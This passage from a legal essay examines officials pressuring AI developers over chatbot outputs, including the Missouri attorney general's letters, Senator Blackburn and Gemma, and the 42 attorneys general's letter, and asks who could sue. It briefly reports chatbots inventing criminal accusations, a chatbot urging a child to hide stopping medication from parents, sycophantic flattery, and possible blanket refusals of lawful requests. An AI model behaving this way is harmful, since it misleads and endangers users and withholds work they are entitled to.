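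The IWF usually flags images that already exist. A hosting company can delete an image, but the model that made it stays the same. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, would let bodies like the IWF examine the model directly. It allows ministers to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to the relevant offences. Testers may check whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether people could use it that way. Besides child abuse material, the law covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, according to the Home Office minister's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025).

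The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but a tester gets the defence only after ministers have made the regulations and granted an authorisation. When it announced the plan, the government gave AI developers and charities such as the IWF as examples of possible testers. If a developer tested its own model, there would be no outside report. The government also planned a group of experts to oversee the testing, protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support the researchers who look at the results, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025).

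The testing provisions do not require developers to submit a model, fix one that fails or delay its release, and they set no other consequence for failing. Ministers can set conditions for the testers, charge them fees and make it a crime to break the conditions, so the testers may have more legal duties than the companies whose models they examine. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners thought the government should do more.

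Another part of the Act makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a child sexual abuse "image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force when the testing power began. It covers things "made or adapted for use for creating" such images, and the government states in its factsheet that the offence will not criminalise AI developers. An ordinary image model that fails a test would therefore probably fall outside it. The test result could still matter if prosecutors took a broader view. One defence to supplying a generator is having had no cause to suspect what it was, and a company that held the tester's report would struggle to use that defence.

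The First Amendment does not bind a British charity or a British minister, so neither can turn an American developer into a US state actor by sending it a report. A court considering an American hotline with a similar job would have to ask the questions the *Ackerman* court asked about NCMEC.

### Capability flags and opinion flags

A reporter uses a capability flag to report that a model can produce illegal material or help somebody do something dangerous, and an opinion flag to report that a model has expressed, or would express, a lawful view that the reporter thinks it should not. Both may arrive through the same channel and lead to the same kind of retraining, but they raise very different objections.

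Child abuse images are the easiest case. The US Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that the First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children. Synthetic images are harder because in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that involved no real child. The government can still punish obscene ones, and the Court did not rule on images that alter pictures of identifiable children, so a flag about a model built around a named victim would face little resistance. Even when a flag is justified, a developer might respond by making its model refuse to draw any child, and illustrators of children's books would lose lawful pictures that no tester had complained about.

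Flags for dangerous capabilities are different because the flagged words may be lawful. The First Amendment generally protects security textbooks that explain how attackers break into computers, for example. The case for these flags depends on officials objecting to what a user could do with the answer rather than the view it expresses, because American judges are most suspicious of government action that targets a viewpoint. A capability flag is also easier to dispute, since the developer can repeat the test and see whether the attack works.

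When an official flags an opinion, the only reason may be that the official disagrees with it. Suppose the election office had complained that the chatbot was too sympathetic to people who want to end postal voting. The developer would have no experiment to repeat, and the office would have an interest in the answer because it runs the postal vote. The office could lawfully make this complaint if it made no threat, but the complaint would be strong evidence of the purpose that *Vullo* requires, whereas a complaint about a software vulnerability would not be.

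The original message about envelopes falls between these two kinds of flag. It concerned a fact that the developer could check against state law. But American law often protects false statements, as the Supreme Court held in 2012 when it struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, so falsity alone would not have entitled the office to compel a change. An office that cared about accuracy would have sent the same message if the chatbot had made the opposite mistake and told voters that officials would accept ballots they in fact reject.

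### When a tester reports political bias

CAISI has already tested models for something like political bias. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested for comparison. The finding was partly factual, since narratives can be false. But CAISI chose which government's narratives to look for, and a model that did well could still have repeated another government's narratives.

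A tester could make the measurement more neutral by using matched requests, as Liu and colleagues did, such as requests for satirical poems about the president and the leader of the opposition. This avoids having to decide which politician deserves mocking, but someone still has to decide which requests are similar. That is harder when the requests concern two claims and one has better evidence. The developer could also pass the test by refusing both poems, which would deny users two lawful answers instead of one.

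Scoring the slant of a model's answers is more troubling, because the tester needs a neutral midpoint to score them against. If a government office chooses the midpoint, its report flags opinions, even if it presents the result as a number. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media moderation, the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. A developer could cite that against an order to rebalance its model, but it would help less against a politely worded report that the developer chose to follow.

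It also matters whether a tester publishes its results. CAISI published its findings on DeepSeek, so the company and others could dispute them, and DeepSeek was not waiting for CAISI's help with a launch. Suppose instead that CAISI privately sent an American developer a similar score for how its model treated the president's policies, during the 30 days when officials had the model before the public did. The developer could quietly retrain the model before release, and users would have no earlier version to compare it with. CAISI's agreements concern national security testing, so it has no obvious reason to send such a score, and a developer that received one could reasonably ask what it had to do with security.

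## Officials who have pressed developers over chatbot answers

American officials have already complained to developers about facts and opinions in chatbots' answers, usually less politely than the election office in the example. In 2025, state attorneys general and a senator sent complaints by letter. The federal government has also used its position as a customer to press developers, first by setting conditions for the models it buys and later by declaring one supplier a security risk.

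### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

In June 2025 researchers at MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI put Donald Trump last, Grok and DeepSeek put him first, and Microsoft's Copilot declined to answer. Some of the group's criticisms concerned evidence, such as that Meta AI had put Joe Biden first while admitting that its search results held no direct information on his stance. But the ranking is a matter of judgment, and a chatbot can give reasons for placing Trump low. When the Jewish news agency JTA put the question to ChatGPT, the answer mentioned Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes and his use of the slur "shylock", according to *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*.

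Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, took up the complaint in letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Bailey (2025) told Microsoft on 9 July that Copilot had rated Trump "dead last", although Copilot was the only chatbot that had not answered in the test he relied on. He wrote that the company's activities fell within his authority under the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, the state's law against false advertising and other deceptive practices. He also suggested that Microsoft might lose a federal "safe harbor", apparently Section 230, because of the answers. He asked for "voluntary compliance" with two questions about political bias and two requests for documents, one of them for every record of why the chatbot ranked Trump unfavourably.

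Bailey was blunter in public. In *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, the Missouri Attorney General's Office announced a "formal demand letter", and Bailey added that deceptive chatbots "may very well violate Missouri law".

Bailey's threat about Section 230 was weak. Brown (2025) explains in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump* that the immunity does not depend on the company being neutral. Even without it, a company is liable only if an answer breaks some law, and no law forbids a low opinion of a president. The consumer protection theory is better in principle, because a company that advertised a neutral chatbot while secretly training it to favour one party might well deceive its customers. But Bailey did not quote any Microsoft advertisement, and a ranking of presidents cannot be false the way a claim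 about a car's fuel consumption can.

A threat can be unlawful even when the official could not carry it out, as the Backpage case against Sheriff Dart showed. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Lakier said that Bailey's power to enforce consumer law did not entitle him to use the prospect of an investigation to change how a chatbot ranks the president. Bailey's public statement is also evidence of his purpose, because it described the answers as "censorship targeted at our President". In his defence, he asked for records and never asked for a different ranking. But the request was so broad that, as Platformer points out, it could cover nearly everything a company had written about training its model. Changing the chatbot's answer would be an easy way for a company to avoid another such letter. Having the chatbot refuse to answer might not work,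 since Bailey also complained that one chatbot had refused.

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, suggested to Platformer that winning in court may not be the aim. Company documents could include emails in which employees mock conservatives, which an official can use to embarrass a company into changing its policies.

It is unclear whether any company changed its chatbot. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or did not reply. No lawsuit followed, according to *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, which the free speech organisation FIRE published later that year. FIRE also believes that the threat "no doubt" put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise ChatGPT's answers. FIRE inferred this from the letter and did not compare answers from before and after the letter was sent. Such a comparison would have been fairly easy, though it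 would have meant asking the question many times, because a chatbot may rank the presidents differently each time.

### Senator Blackburn and Gemma

Gemma is a family of Google models whose weights anyone can download. In October 2025 the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware, alleging that its AI products had falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. A week later Markham Erickson, Google's vice president for government affairs, testified at a Senate hearing on jawboning. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes the hearing as one of a series on claims that the Biden administration had coerced social media companies.

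Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, told Erickson that Gemma had invented both the allegations against Starbuck and a story that she had defended him. Erickson replied that language models are known to hallucinate. Blackburn answered "Shut it down", according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Eviscerates Meta for Lobbying Against Kids Online Safety Act* (2025). Erickson also told the senators that openness about the government's dealings with companies was essential to public trust, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Endorse Transparency on Government Communications* (2025).

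The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive about a worse answer. Asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma made up a state trooper who alleged non-consensual acts during a 1987 campaign. Her campaign was actually in 1998, the trooper did not exist, and the links it gave led to error pages or unrelated articles. She gave Google a week to explain the answer, describe its work against political bias, and list the steps it would take to remove the false material. She also repeated that Google should shut the model down until the company could control it.

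On 31 October, a day after the letter, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website where developers try out models. VentureBeat quotes the company as saying that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, and that it had never intended the model for consumers. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and copies already downloaded were unaffected.

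Blackburn had a strong complaint about the rape allegation. A false accusation of a crime can be defamation, and the First Amendment allows a public figure to recover damages if the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Any private citizen could have sent Google the same message, and Blackburn kept that right when she was elected. Her claim of a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures" is harder to check. It would require asking the same questions about liberals, because two invented scandals about conservatives do not establish a pattern of bias on their own.

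A senator cannot fine Google or order it to withdraw a product, but she can question its executives in public and propose laws. *Vullo* left open when an individual legislator's pressure becomes coercive. Google's behaviour suggests it felt able to refuse. In November Blackburn complained that Google had left Gemma's weights available to developers, who had built them into hundreds of applications. According to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Google had replied to her letter that hallucinations were unavoidable and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was enough. She answered that Google evidently knew how to prevent the invented accusation, because Gemini, its main chatbot, did not make it.

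The timing suggests that Blackburn's complaint prompted the removal. Google's announcement did not refer to the specifics of her letter, according to a TechCrunch article reprinted in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025). But if she described Google's later reply accurately, the company treated the removal as its answer to her.

Starbuck's lawsuit is another possible cause. He filed it nine days before the announcement, having complained to Google publicly since December 2023 and written to its legal department twice that summer, according to his court filing, which Judge Adams (2026) summarises in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. A company facing a defamation claim has an obvious reason to keep the public away from a model that invents crimes, and this claim was serious enough that Adams refused to dismiss it in July 2026. The complaint and the lawsuit may both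 have mattered, but only Google's internal records could show how much. By April 2026 Google was offering two models from the next generation, Gemma 4, in AI Studio, according to The Next Web (2026), so the family was absent from the site for about five months.

### Forty-two attorneys general

On 9 December 2025 the attorneys general of 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Character Technologies. The signatories came from both parties and included Bailey's successor in Missouri. The state attorneys general (2025) objected to two kinds of answer. "Sycophantic" outputs are aimed at winning the user's approval, for instance by flattering people or encouraging impulsive acts. "Delusional" outputs are false or likely to mislead the user, including any in which the chatbot presents itself as human.

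They cited news reports that linked chatbots to several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California. They also listed conversations that parents had reported. In one, a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide this from the child's parents.

The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to 16 changes by 16 January 2026. These included testing models for these outputs before release, recalling products they could not fix, warning users on the screen where they type, letting outside auditors examine their models, and tying employees' and managers' performance measures to safety. The officials wrote that failing to add safeguards might violate state law and that developers might also be held accountable under criminal codes.

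Other letters around the same time were at least as threatening. In August, 44 attorneys general told chatbot companies that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children, according to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. Kansas's attorney general, who did not sign the December letter, wrote his own a week later and threatened civil and criminal liability, according to the Kansas Attorney General's Office's *Kobach Confronts Big Tech's AI Companion Chatbots* (2025).

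These officials had a much better reason to intervene than Bailey did. States can enforce valid laws on dangerous products, deceptive marketing and children's privacy, and *Bantam Books* leaves officials free to help companies comply with such laws. But the letter defines "delusional" so broadly that the term covers every false answer, including the one about undated envelopes, and any story in which the chatbot plays a character who insists on being real. The attorneys general also did not separate the changes that existing law required from those they merely wanted. Max Silverstein had a similar problem with the Rhode Island commission's notices. A cautious developer might make its model avoid grief, anger or role-play altogether, although many adults use chatbots for those purposes without coming to harm.

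Some of the requested changes would help people who suspect that officials have influenced a model. The state attorneys general wanted companies to log incidents publicly and to publish the specific changes they made to training data and fine-tuning after finding a harmful output. If the developer in the postal-ballot example had done this, the voter might have learned that a correction about envelopes caused the refusals.

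Any later change at these companies would be hard to attribute to the letter. *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill, 2026) lists other pressures from the same months, including lawsuits over suicides, a Federal Trade Commission demand for information from five companies, and a California law on companion chatbots that took effect on 1 January. State legislators introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2026). Companies also had their own reasons to act. OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering update to GPT-4o seven months before the attorneys general wrote.

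In June 2026 several states went further and subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) does not connect the subpoena with the December letter. OpenAI said it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and pointed to its age prediction and parental tools. Florida, whose attorney general had signed the December letter, sued the company the same month over two shootings. A developer that received a similar letter now would have more reason to think litigation could follow.

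### How the letters compare

The four factors that appeals courts use to identify coercion give a rough comparison of the three episodes:

| Factor | Missouri letters | Blackburn's letter | 42 attorneys general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Mocking, but asks for "voluntary compliance" | Angry, with a demand to shut the model down | Insistent, with a polite closing |
| Authority over the company | Can investigate and sue under consumer law | None of her own | Can investigate and sue, and some can prosecute |
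| Recipient's perception | Unknown | Unknown, though Google did only part of what she asked | Unknown |
| Adverse consequences mentioned | Breach of state law and loss of federal immunity | None | Breach of civil and criminal laws |

By these factors, the 42 attorneys general applied at least as much pressure as Bailey, but their letter is easier to defend because purpose also matters under *Vullo*. Bailey objected to a political judgment about the president, while the attorneys general objected mostly to conversations that hurt people. Most of what they asked for would have applied regardless of the chatbot's political slant.

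The Missouri letters are the clearest case of coercion among the three. A judge who required overwhelming pressure might still reject the claim, because Bailey never sued and the companies may have ignored him. Under Lakier's rule, neither point would matter. Blackburn's letter is the weakest case, mainly because she had no enforcement power and named no penalty.

### Conditions on what the government buys

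On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Bailey's letters, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires that a model not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

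Trump justified the order partly by complaining about particular outputs, such as pictures in which an unnamed company's model had changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers. If a supplier breaks the terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued the implementing guidance in December 2025. Agencies are to ask suppliers for documents such as acceptable use policies and model descriptions, and to ask them to give users a way to report answers that breach the principles. Any federal employee who uses the chatbot could then report an answer to the developer. The employee can't compel a change, but the employee's agency could cancel the contract.

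The government has a good argument that it may choose what it buys. An agency may reject a chatbot that answers taxpayers' questions badly, just as it may reject a badly written leaflet. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning projects on condition that they did not counsel patients about abortion within the funded project. Trump's order also does not restrict private sales, and a supplier that dislikes the terms can decline the contract. Suppliers can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or its test results.

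The objection to neutrality terms in government contracts is that they can affect other customers, because a developer usually sells the same underlying model to everybody. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that organisations receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government may define the work it pays for but may not use its money to control what the recipient says outside that work. If a developer meets the neutrality terms by adding an instruction to the system prompt of the government's version, the condition affects only what the government buys. If it retrains the shared model, students, journalists and others who have nothing to do with the contract also get different answers.

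The retraining would be the developer's choice, because the order does not require it to use one model for all its customers. Large customers often influence products that other people buy, and that alone does not make the product the government's. But officials would be in a weaker position if they knew that suppliers would retrain the shared model and wanted them to. The order's example of dogma would not help them either, because "DEI" belongs to one side of American politics and the order names no dogma from the other side. A supplier could reasonably conclude that left-leaning answers carry more risk than right-leaning ones.

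The coercion factors fit the order less well than they fit the letters, because the order is public and formal, and a supplier could challenge a contract term or a cancellation in court. But the financial inducement is real. Platformer noted that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI won defence contracts worth up to $200 million each in the month Trump signed the order. That autumn OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their models' political balance. The timing alone does not show that the order caused them, since companies with customers of every political persuasion have good commercial reasons to run such tests.

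### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use the company's model, Claude, not about an answer that anyone had flagged. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers considered a danger to the systems that depend on them.

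In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one of the two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's other designation, which was made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

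Here the government did more than threaten, so the natural claim is retaliation rather than coercion. Anthropic and the government agree that they had quarrelled over the restrictions, but Anthropic attributes the designations that followed to its speech, while the government attributes them to security. The California court rejected the security explanation for one designation and the appeals court accepted it for the other, so the rulings do not settle the government's motive for both.

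The appeals court's reasoning could also affect developers that receive flags. A developer can correct an answer about envelopes only because it can still influence its model after release, and the majority treated this influence as a danger when the military is the customer. A developer might respond by giving the Pentagon a separate version that the developer cannot alter. The government's conditions would then not apply to the public chatbot, but corrections to the public version would no longer reach the government's.

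In addition to the designation, the Trump administration directed Anthropic in June 2026 to shut off two models to users abroad for national security reasons, Condon reports. A developer that later received a polite flag from a federal office might remember both episodes, but a dispute with the Pentagon would be weak evidence of a threat from an office that had no part in it. The developer would need something connecting the dispute to the flag, such as an official who mentioned Anthropic while asking for a change.

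## Whose speech is lost and who can sue

Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because the government had singled it out and given it a strong commercial reason to fight. A voter whose chatbot no longer discusses postal ballots is in a weaker position. The voter's lawyers would have to identify the protected expression that disappeared when the developer retrained the model, and show that the voter has standing to sue over its loss even though the developer made the change and may be content with it.

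### The developer's choices and the reader's interest

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not worked out everything the laws covered. But a majority said that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own content standards, as an editor does with a newspaper page. A developer does something comparable when it writes a model policy. If it decides that its chatbot will not recommend candidates, an official who forced it to drop that rule would be interfering with its speech.

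The same protection may not extend to every sentence the model produces. For example, nobody at the company chose to tell voters that undated ballots are invalid. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a person has made any expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let the tool decide which posts qualify. Justice Samuel Alito noted that even the programmers may not understand why such a system makes its decisions. Neither remark settles the question for chatbots, but a court could protect the written policy more readily than an individual answer.

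*Moody* complicates the voter's case because it also protects a developer's decision to say nothing about postal ballots. If the developer made that decision freely, the First Amendment is an obstacle to any law or court order requiring the chatbot to discuss them again. The voter can invoke the developer's editorial freedom only by showing that officials overrode it, and the developer would then be the more natural plaintiff.

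The voter has a more direct interest as a reader. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. One item was a Chinese magazine whose publisher in Beijing had no First Amendment rights. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who would have read it. People who read a chatbot's output likewise have constitutional rights, even though the chatbot has none.

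A reader's right to receive information presupposes a willing speaker, as the Supreme Court noted in 1976 when consumer groups successfully challenged Virginia's ban on advertising prescription drug prices. A developer that stopped discussing postal ballots under threat is arguably still a willing speaker, because it would discuss them if officials left it alone, but a developer that was glad to drop the subject is not. The reader's claim therefore depends partly on what the developer wanted, and the best evidence of that is inside the company.

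Sometimes the user is the speaker, as when someone asks a chatbot for a satirical poem and publishes it. In October 2024 a federal judge in California blocked most of a state law against deceptive election media at the request of a man who had used an AI-generated voice to parody a Kamala Harris advertisement. That law exposed him to lawsuits for publishing, whereas a chatbot's refusal leaves the user free to write the poem some other way. A voter who asks a chatbot for an election deadline isn't trying to publish anything.

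### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

All of these claims assume that a chatbot's answers are speech, at least for somebody. The leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, arose from one of the deaths that the 42 attorneys general cited in their letter. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with an invented character on the chatbot service Character.AI. She sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida.

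The defendants argued that judges had dismissed earlier lawsuits blaming songs, films and games for suicide or violence, because those works are speech. They also argued that users have a right to receive words whatever their source. Garcia argued that speech conveys somebody's message, whereas a language model predicts the next word without meaning anything by it.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive information, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. She thought the defendants had listed other protected media without explaining how a language model's words resemble them in the relevant way. She did not rule that outputs fall outside the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court considered the question.

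Scholars had already disagreed over whether AI outputs are protected speech. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that the First Amendment generally covers outputs, mainly because listeners have rights and partly because companies shape what their models say. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a developer does not communicate a particular message through a system that can say almost anything and whose answers it cannot foresee. He worried that if every output were protected, laws limiting dangerous capabilities, such as explaining how to build weapons, would have to satisfy the strict tests that courts apply to censorship.

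Defamation claims over chatbot output fit poorly with the idea that it is nobody's speech, because they treat a chatbot's false statement as something the company may have to answer for as its publisher. Starbuck's claim against Google is one example. Another came from Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an accused embezzler. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in that case two days before Conway's decision, partly because Walters, as a public figure, had not proved the degree of fault that the First Amendment requires.

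If courts accepted Garcia's argument in full, a state could order chatbots to be silent about postal ballots, and neither the developer nor the postal voter could object under the First Amendment. Courts could avoid that result and still let families like Garcia's sue. The Supreme Court explained in *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) that a city may punish someone for burning a flag under an ordinance against outdoor fires, but not under an ordinance against dishonouring the flag. The burning is conduct, but the Constitution still forbids the government to punish it for its message. By analogy, a court could hold a company liable for a dangerously designed chatbot and still forbid officials to suppress what chatbots say about voting.

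This seems the better approach for cases about flags, where the official's purpose matters most anyway. It would do little to help the voter in the original example, since the office wanted an accurate answer rather than silence.

### What the plaintiffs in *Murthy* could not show

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) was called *Missouri v. Biden* when the Fifth Circuit decided it. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users, three of them doctors who had criticised pandemic policy, asked for an order forbidding federal officials to press platforms to suppress speech. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that none of them had standing. Justice Barrett's majority opinion did not decide whether officials had coerced anyone.

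The plaintiffs wanted an order governing future conduct, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict them again because of something officials did. Earlier restrictions were evidence of that risk only if officials had caused them, and the platforms, which were not defendants, had made those decisions. The Court therefore wanted proof that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted a particular plaintiff's speech on it.

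Most of the evidence was more general. The platforms had their own reasons to remove false claims about the pandemic, and they had tightened their rules before many of the officials' messages. The majority thought that Jill Hines, who ran a Louisiana group opposed to vaccine and mask mandates, had the best case, but Facebook had begun restricting her pages before nearly all of its contacts with the White House and the CDC. Some of the evidence was also weaker than the trial judge had thought. The judge had described a streamlined process for "censorship requests" at Twitter, but in the underlying exchange, a White House official had asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had told the official about a portal for similar problems.

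Some of this is easier to prove with a retrained model, because every user gets the same refusals. The voter would not have to show that anyone had targeted them, whereas each user in *Murthy* had to explain their own removals because platforms make decisions about individual accounts. If the chatbot answered questions about postal ballots in September and refused them in October, and the office wrote in between, the sequence would closely match what the Court required. But the voter would have difficulty getting the date of the change and the office's message, because they have no deleted post to start from and many other things can change a model. A developer that had already been making its chatbot more cautious about elections could also say the change was its own decision, as Facebook could with Hines.

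The plaintiffs also had trouble showing that the harm would continue. Officials' contacts with the platforms about the pandemic had declined sharply by 2022. The majority reasoned that once the pressure stopped, the platforms were free to keep or abandon their policies, "even those tainted by initial governmental coercion". A chatbot's refusal is a continuing injury because the voter meets it with every new question. But if the office sent one message and then sent no more, a judge following *Murthy* could treat each later refusal as the developer's own choice, even though the model's weights would still reflect the message.

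An injunction might not have helped the plaintiffs, because ordering officials to stop writing to Facebook would not require Facebook to restore anything. A similar order against the election office would leave the model unchanged. Only the developer could restore the lost answers, through more training, and *Moody* makes it hard for a court to require that.

Finally, the plaintiffs said that censorship of other people had deprived them of things they wanted to read. The majority called this theory "startlingly broad", because it would let any user sue over anybody's deleted post, and required a listener to have a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker". Its example was a 1972 case in which American professors had invited a Belgian Marxist, Ernest Mandel, to speak in the United States and the government had refused him a visa. The voter's connection to the chatbot is arguably closer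 than the plaintiffs' connection to strangers' posts, because the voter asked it a question directly and it refused to answer. A person who merely heard that the chatbot avoids discussing postal ballots would have no such connection.

Alito's dissent, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, argued that Hines had shown enough. He predicted that officials who read the decision together with *Vullo* would conclude that a coercive campaign may get by if it is sophisticated enough. A private message from an official that leads a developer to retrain its model could be an example.

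Later cases show how much depends on the evidence. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that even Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whom White House staff had complained about by name, lacked standing for an injunction. By contrast, *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* (Masnick, 2026) cites an April 2026 ruling against Pam Bondi over her demands as attorney general that platforms remove speech. She had boasted about the removals on Fox News, so nobody had to reconstruct the link between her demands and the removals.

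### Plaintiffs with a better chance than the voter

The voter could avoid some of these problems by asking for money instead of an injunction. Damages compensate for a past loss, so the voter would not have to predict another one. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a claim for nominal damages, which can be as little as a dollar, is enough of a remedy for a completed violation of a plaintiff's rights. Federal law lets people sue state and local officials personally for such violations, which is how the NRA sued Vullo. But officials have immunity unless the law was clearly established when they acted, and the Second Circuit dismissed the NRA's case on that ground in 2025. The voter would still have to show that the office's message caused the refusals.

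The developer would establish standing most easily because it received the message, knows what it changed, and has its own editorial freedom at stake. But it also has the least reason to sue over one abandoned topic, and disclosing what happened would mean admitting both the original error and the refusals.

A business customer might be a more promising plaintiff. Suppose a charity pays to use the model in a helpline for voters. If the model stops answering questions about postal ballots, the charity loses a service it paid for and has to hire people to answer calls. It probably has records of the model's earlier answers, so it can show when the change happened. Like the publishers in *Bantam Books*, it could sue even if the developer that gave in did not, but it would first need to find out that officials had been involved.

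### The consent decree of March 2026

The *Murthy* litigation ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The Justice Department and the plaintiffs agreed to it on 23 March 2026, and Judge Terry Doughty signed it. According to *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, the decree bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from threatening social media companies with punishment to make them remove or suppress protected speech. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* adds that the state can enforce the decree against the federal government.

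The decree runs for ten years and covers Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. It protects only the plaintiffs' own accounts and posts by officials of the two states. It leaves out AI developers, as well as the White House and the FBI, which the Fifth Circuit's injunction had covered. If CISA threatened a company over a chatbot's answers about voting, nobody could use the decree to stop it.

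Its terms are still a useful model of where officials might draw the line. The agencies may give companies information to use as they wish, and may call posts wrong, as long as they do not attach a threat, so the envelope message would be lawful. They also may not "unilaterally direct or veto" a company's moderation decisions. That restriction applies even without a threat, and it would cover an arrangement where every flag from an election office automatically retrains the model. However, the exception for action authorised by statute or regulation is wide, and a future administration could rely on it heavily.

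The settlement is weak evidence of what the law requires, because the two sides had little left to dispute. On his first day back in office, President Trump had issued an executive order condemning the Biden administration's dealings with platforms. The Washington Post's editorial board nevertheless praised the decree as something future litigants could quote against the government, according to MTSU.

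### What the JAWBONE Act would change

The *Justice Against Weaponized Bureaucratic Overreach to Networked Expression (JAWBONE) Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would do far more for people in the voter's position if the official involved were federal. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced it on 11 June 2026. It would prohibit federal agencies, officers and employees from coercing, or attempting to coerce, a broadcaster, online service or AI provider into changing content.

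Under the bill, to coerce means to take a "harmful, hostile, or unfavorable action", to threaten one or to imply that one is possible. Judges would weigh the official's tone, the agency's authority over the recipient and any mention of adverse consequences, as they do now. They would also consider:

- whether the message was private or public;
- whether the official included a disclaimer that it had no legal force;
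- whether it contained facts that could help the recipient decide;
- whether its purpose was to help the recipient comply with existing law;
- whether it led the recipient to act against its own policies.

The definition does not require a threat strong enough to overwhelm anyone, so it is closer to Lakier's reading of *Vullo* than to the Ninth Circuit's test. But it does not mention promises. An offer of leniency was central to the NRA's complaint, and a plaintiff with a similar claim would have to argue that withholding a favour is an unfavourable action. Read strictly, the definition would also not cover a company that rewrote its policy under pressure and then followed the new one, because the company would not have acted against its own rules.

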